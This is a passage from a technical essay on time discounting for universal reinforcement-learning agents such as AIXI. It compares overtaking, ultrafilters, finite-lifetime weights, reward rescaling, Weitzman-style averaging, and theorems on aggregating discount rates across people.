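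Lauwers also shows how to make overtaking complete. The method uses an ultrafilter, which classifies every set of time steps as large or small. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large, every finite set is small, and the overlap of any two large sets is large. One stream is then at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high on a large set of steps. In the repeating example, the first stream leads at steps 1, 5, 9, …, the second leads at steps 3, 7, 11, …, and they are level at even steps. Exactly one of these three sets is large, and that set decides the comparison. The agent no longer favours any single date, but its ranking can depend on which infinite sets of dates count as large. Nothing about the dates explains that choice, and no one can write down an ultrafilter of this kind.

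Ramsey had avoided infinite totals differently, by minimising the total shortfall from Bliss, which is finite if a society reaches Bliss or approaches it quickly enough. An agent could likewise minimise the sum of 1 − r_t over all steps. Among streams with a finite shortfall, this method gives each stream a number and meets both conditions. But if the best available reward is 0.9, every policy has an infinite shortfall, so they all tie. The agent could measure the shortfall from 0.9 instead, but only if it already knew that 0.9 was the highest reward available.

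The remaining option is to assume that the future is finite. If an agent knows that it will live for exactly m steps, it can give each of them a weight of 1/m and meet every condition in the table. If it does not know m, it can weight each step by the probability of living that long. Sidgwick allowed for such uncertainty. However, these weights may have an infinite sum, as they do under the uniform belief about survival chances. The agent also has no neutral belief to use instead, because there is no uniform distribution over all possible lifetimes.

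An agent that is sure its life will end can guarantee a finite value by maximising its expected average reward per step of life. If it lives for m steps, each counts for 1/m, so the weights add up to 1 whatever it believes about m. If its chance of reaching step t is 1/t, its expected lifetime is infinite, and the weight of step t is about 1/(2t²) for large t, which is close to a multiple of the quadratic discount. However, a longer life then has no value in itself. If the agent could influence how long it lived, it would prefer ten steps with a reward of 0.6 to a thousand steps with a reward of 0.5.

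## Whether the discount belongs to rationality or to the agent's goals

No summable discount treats all times alike, so a designer has to favour some times over others. How the designer could justify that choice depends on what a discount is. On the rationality reading, it is a rule of rational choice, as Bayes's rule is a rule for changing beliefs. One discount function is then right for every agent, and an agent with a different one is making a mistake. On the goal reading, the discount is part of the agent's goal. The designer supplies it along with the rewards, and there is no function that every agent ought to have.

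The theory of universal agents mostly treats the discount function as part of the agent's goals. Leike and Hutter fix a discount function before they define AIXI. Lattimore and Hutter accept that an agent can be rational even if its discount function is time-inconsistent. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) states that the standard geometric formula does not follow from rationality and that economists chose it because it is easy to work with.

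Rationality might still settle part of the question. Pitis derived a discount factor from seven axioms of rational preference, but the axioms leave its size open and let it vary between situations. *Universal Intelligence* distinguishes discounting's role in keeping the sum of rewards finite from its role in expressing a preference between times. An agent that compares sums of rewards over an endless future needs those sums to be finite, but every summable discount sequence ensures this, so the candidate functions differ only in the preference they express between times.

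### Two agents that differ only in patience

Suppose two agents have the same beliefs and receive the same rewards, but one has γ = 0.9 and the other γ = 0.99. Each can take a reward of 0.5 now or a reward of 1 in ten steps. The first agent values the later reward at 0.35 and takes the 0.5. The second values it at 0.90 and waits.

Neither agent has miscalculated. They make the same predictions, so later observations can't favour one over the other, as they could if the agents disagreed about a probability. A critic of pure time preference could call the first agent too impatient, but the same criticism applies to the second, which values a reward 100 steps away at 0.37. The critic can ask both agents for more patience but can't say which discount they should have, because for every summable discount there is a more far-sighted one.

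The answer changes if the discount represents the risk of death. If both agents face a 1% risk at every step and care equally about all rewards during their lives, the agent with γ = 0.9 acts as if the risk were 10%, a factual error that evidence could correct. A discount that represents risk is therefore part of the agent's beliefs, while any remaining time preference is part of its goals.

### Imitating one discount with another

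The line between discounts and rewards is less sharp than this suggests, because a designer can get the effect of one discount by rescaling the rewards under another. Suppose an agent has weights δ_t, all positive, and the designer wants it to act as if it had weights γ_t. The designer replaces each reward r_t with

r′_t = (γ_t/δ_t) · r_t.

Then δ_t r′_t = γ_t r_t at every step, so the agent ranks policies exactly as it would with the weights γ_t and the original rewards.

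To make an agent with γ = 0.99 imitate one with γ = 0.9, the designer multiplies the reward at step t by (0.9/0.99)^t. A reward of 1 becomes 0.39 at step 10 and 0.00007 at step 100. Making the γ = 0.9 agent imitate the γ = 0.99 agent requires multiplying by 1.1^t, which turns a reward of 1 into 2.6 at step 10 and about 13,800 at step 100. No constant rescaling can keep these rewards below 1 forever, so only the γ = 0.99 agent can imitate the other.

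This makes it harder to argue that the discount belongs to rationality. If rationality required γ = 0.99, a designer who wanted the behaviour of γ = 0.9 could comply and still get it by shrinking later rewards progressively more. The requirement would therefore rule out no behaviour unless something else fixed how large the reward at each date should be. Those sizes are fixed if the reward measures a person's well-being, since shrinking it would misreport how well off the person is, but not if the reward is only a training signal.

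For a universal agent, the imitation is also inexact unless the agent's beliefs change to match. An agent with a built-in discount of 0.9 doesn't have to learn its weights, but one that receives rewards of 0.91, 0.83 and 0.75 has to learn that the rewards are shrinking. AIXI gives slightly less weight to programs that shrink rewards because such programs are longer.

### Whose discount?

If the discount is part of the goal, the designer still has to decide whose preferences it should express. One option is to ask experts. Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje surveyed experts on the discount rate for public projects, and Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes their results. For pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. At 0.5% a year, a reward loses half its weight in about 139 years,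 and an agent that acts once a second would need a γ of about 1 − 1.6 × 10^(−10). A rate of zero doesn't work for an agent that may live forever, because the weights would have an infinite sum.

Another option is to infer a discount from how people behave. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, by Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, proposes a method for this. The observer knows the rewards and how the environment works, and assumes that the person acts optimally under a discount curve with a few unknown parameters. The data are the times at which the person switches actions and the state at each switch. Both actions must have the same value at a switch, so the method looks for the parameters that minimize the sum of squared differences between the two values across all observed switches. Neural networks estimate the values and how they change with the parameters.

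Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, using two-parameter hyperbolic curves. In one task, the simulated person either spent income immediately or invested it at a varying interest rate. In the other, the person moved a point along a line towards a small nearby reward or a large distant one. They added random noise to the switching times and found that the error was small near the true parameters. They had not yet tried the method on human subjects.

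The assumption that the observer knows the rewards is demanding. Suppose a person can have 0.5 at every step, or wait 50 steps and then have 1 at every step, and at age 50 starts to prefer waiting. Under a power discount, half of the remaining weight must lie beyond step 100, so 2^(1−β) = 1/2 and β is 2. But if the person values the later reward at 0.8, 62.5% of the remaining weight must lie beyond the wait, and the same switch implies a β of about 1.68. An observer who knows the discount and wants to infer the rewards has a similar problem. Skalse and Abate note that several reward functions can usually explain the same behaviour, and they extend the analysis of this ambiguity to agents with non-exponential discounting.

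The method also assumes that the person is time-consistent, and it explains growing patience as learning about risk. A person who restarts the same hyperbolic curve every morning does not fit this model and has no single set of weights for a designer to copy. In the earlier gym example, the designer could not learn by observing the person more closely whether to serve their preferences from before or after joining.

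### Averaging the discounts of people who disagree

People with clear and consistent discounts may still discount differently. The simplest compromise is to average their weights. The table shows this average for one person with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.99. The last column gives the factor by which the average falls at the next step.

| Step | 0.9^t | 0.99^t | Average | Patient person's share | Factor for the next step |
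|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.945 | 52% | 0.947 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 72% | 0.965 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.366 | 0.183 | 99.99% | 0.990 |

By step 100 the average shrinks at almost exactly the same rate as the patient person's discount. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, proved the general result for uncertain interest rates. His main point is that one should average the discount factors for each date, not the rates. Averaging 0.9 and 0.99 first gives 0.945, and 0.945^100 is 0.0035, about a fiftieth of the figure in the table.

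In his model, the effective rate at each date is an average of the possible rates, weighted by their probabilities and discount factors. When each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under those weights. It therefore keeps falling towards the lowest rate.

In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) applied the same approach to the opinions of 2,160 economists and found that the effective rate declines significantly over time even if every economist believes in a constant rate. But averaging opinions needs a different justification from averaging over an unknown interest rate. The interest rate is a fact about the world, and averaging the possible discount factors gives the expected present value of a payment. People who disagree about patience need not be uncertain about anything, so an average of their weights is a compromise between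 them.

*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) defends the compromise on the grounds that impatient people hardly care about the distant future, so it matters little if their views have almost no weight there. However, they may have to give up rewards now for the sake of later benefits. In the example, the patient person supplies 92% of the total weight over all time, so their preferences dominate any choice between a reward now and a permanent improvement later.

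The result also depends on how the designer scales the two sets of weights. If each set must first add up to 1, the patient person's share at step 10 falls from 72% to 19%, but at step 100 it is still 99.9%.

### Consistency, stationarity and a shared say

A group that averages its members' discounts again at each step can reverse its plans even if every member is consistent. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of Constantine, with a discount factor of 0.5, and Patience, with one of 0.8. Together they value 10 units today at 20 and 15 units tomorrow at 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further away, the values are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15, but when the day comes they take the 10.

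Jackson and Yariv prove a theorem that covers every smooth way of combining preferences into one utility function. If the members' discount factors differ and the group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do, then the group's preferences are time-consistent only if one member dictates them. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes shift-invariance, which together with their other conditions requires geometric weights. An average of two different geometric sequences is not geometric, as the last column of the table shows. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), also covers voting and shows that without a dictator, a group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

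Zuber had obtained a related result in *The aggregation of preferences* (2011). If society's preferences respect unanimity, ignore the past and are time-consistent, then each person's utility must be a sum over time, and society's must be a weighted sum of these utilities. If society's preferences are also stationary, everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) shows that a group can share decisions and stay consistent if it gives up time invariance, the requirement to rank future options the same way at every date. To do this, the group must multiply each person's influence by that person's own discount factor at every step. This is the same as averaging the weights once, from a fixed starting date, and keeping the result. The table shows how influence shifts between two people who start with equal shares and have discount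 factors γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. At step 100, the impatient person still has preferences about the next few steps but almost no say over them.

Millner and Heal defend this with a story about twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers within ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner who then reset their influence to be equal would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would consider unfair. But the defence relies on the same people being present throughout. If an agent's users change, the new users never had the early influence that Ada had.

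People's own preferences when they decide for a group are harder to determine. Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, report that three quarters of the subjects who chose on behalf of others were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. Millner and Heal object that the subjects never had a chance to revise an earlier plan. The experiment therefore shows that the subjects' preferences were not shift-invariant, but it does not show that they would have abandoned a plan.

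The same conflict arises within one agent that has several objectives. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that can work for a reward of 0.3 per step with γ = 0.9, or play for 0.5 per step with γ = 0.5. Its best plan is to play once and then work forever, which has a total value of 3.2. If it adds up the two values again at each step, it always postpones work and gets a value of 1, the lowest of the plans Pitis compares. The agent can avoid this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after every step, which requires remembering only one extra number per objective.

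Pitis also asks, but does not answer, whether there is an "objective" time preference that everyone should have. If one existed, as the rationality reading implies, a designer could correct people's discounts before combining them, and the conflict would disappear.

### What the remaining principles assume

The best case for treating the discount as part of rationality is to base it on the agent's expected lifetime, because the discount then represents a belief about how long the agent will survive. This relies on the premises of the earlier argument from mortality, including the premise that the agent cannot affect its chance of survival. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that people are often more willing to keep an agent running if its outputs are good, so this premise may well be false.

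The same work mentions the option of choosing an enormous lifetime with a short description, such as 2^(2^16) steps. This choice is not neutral either. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent can take l days of holiday after working √l days in a row. An agent with a lifetime of m days does best to work for about √m days and then rest until the end. With a lifetime of 2^(2^16) days, it would work for about 10^9,864 days before its first holiday.

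Choosing a discount function by symmetry assumes that some change in how we measure time should make no difference. If the change is a delay, the result is geometric discounting, and if it is a change of unit, the result is a power law. Only equal weights satisfy both conditions, and their sum is infinite, so a designer must choose one symmetry and then set the value of its parameter, γ for geometric discounting or β for the power law.

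Anyone who chooses the discount with the best theorems has to assume a class of environments and a standard of success. Geometric discounting has the strongest known guarantee for all computable environments, while discounts with growing horizons do better in ergodic Markov decision processes. The subgeometric discount might be the best compromise, since none of the general statements compared earlier fails for it. But the same proofs cover many other discounts whose horizons grow more slowly than age, so they do not single out one function.

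Designers also should not choose a goal because an agent can provably achieve it, since the goal defines what counts as success and should come first. If they chose rewards this way, they could give the agent a reward of 1/2 at every step whatever it did, which would make every policy optimal and the agent useless. Changing the discount can have the same effect as rescaling rewards, so it is hard to see why discounts should be an exception.

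Designers rarely have exact preferences about time. A designer may be sure that an agent should look decades ahead, yet have no view on which of several far-sighted discount functions it should use. It is then reasonable to pick the one under which the agent can provably learn, because the designer is using the theorems only to choose among functions that already fit the goal.

This reply does not justify replacing a discount that the designer endorses. Suppose the designer's weights are quadratic, but the agent uses the subgeometric discount because that discount has better guarantees. At age 100, the agent can receive a reward of 1/2 at every step, or wait 50 steps and then receive 1 at every step. It takes the 1/2, although waiting is worth 0.67 by the designer's weights.

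If the designer trusts AIXI's prior, AIXI with the quadratic discount is already the best agent for maximizing expected reward under that discount. A designer who distrusts the prior can keep the discount and change how the agent explores, for example by using Thompson sampling.
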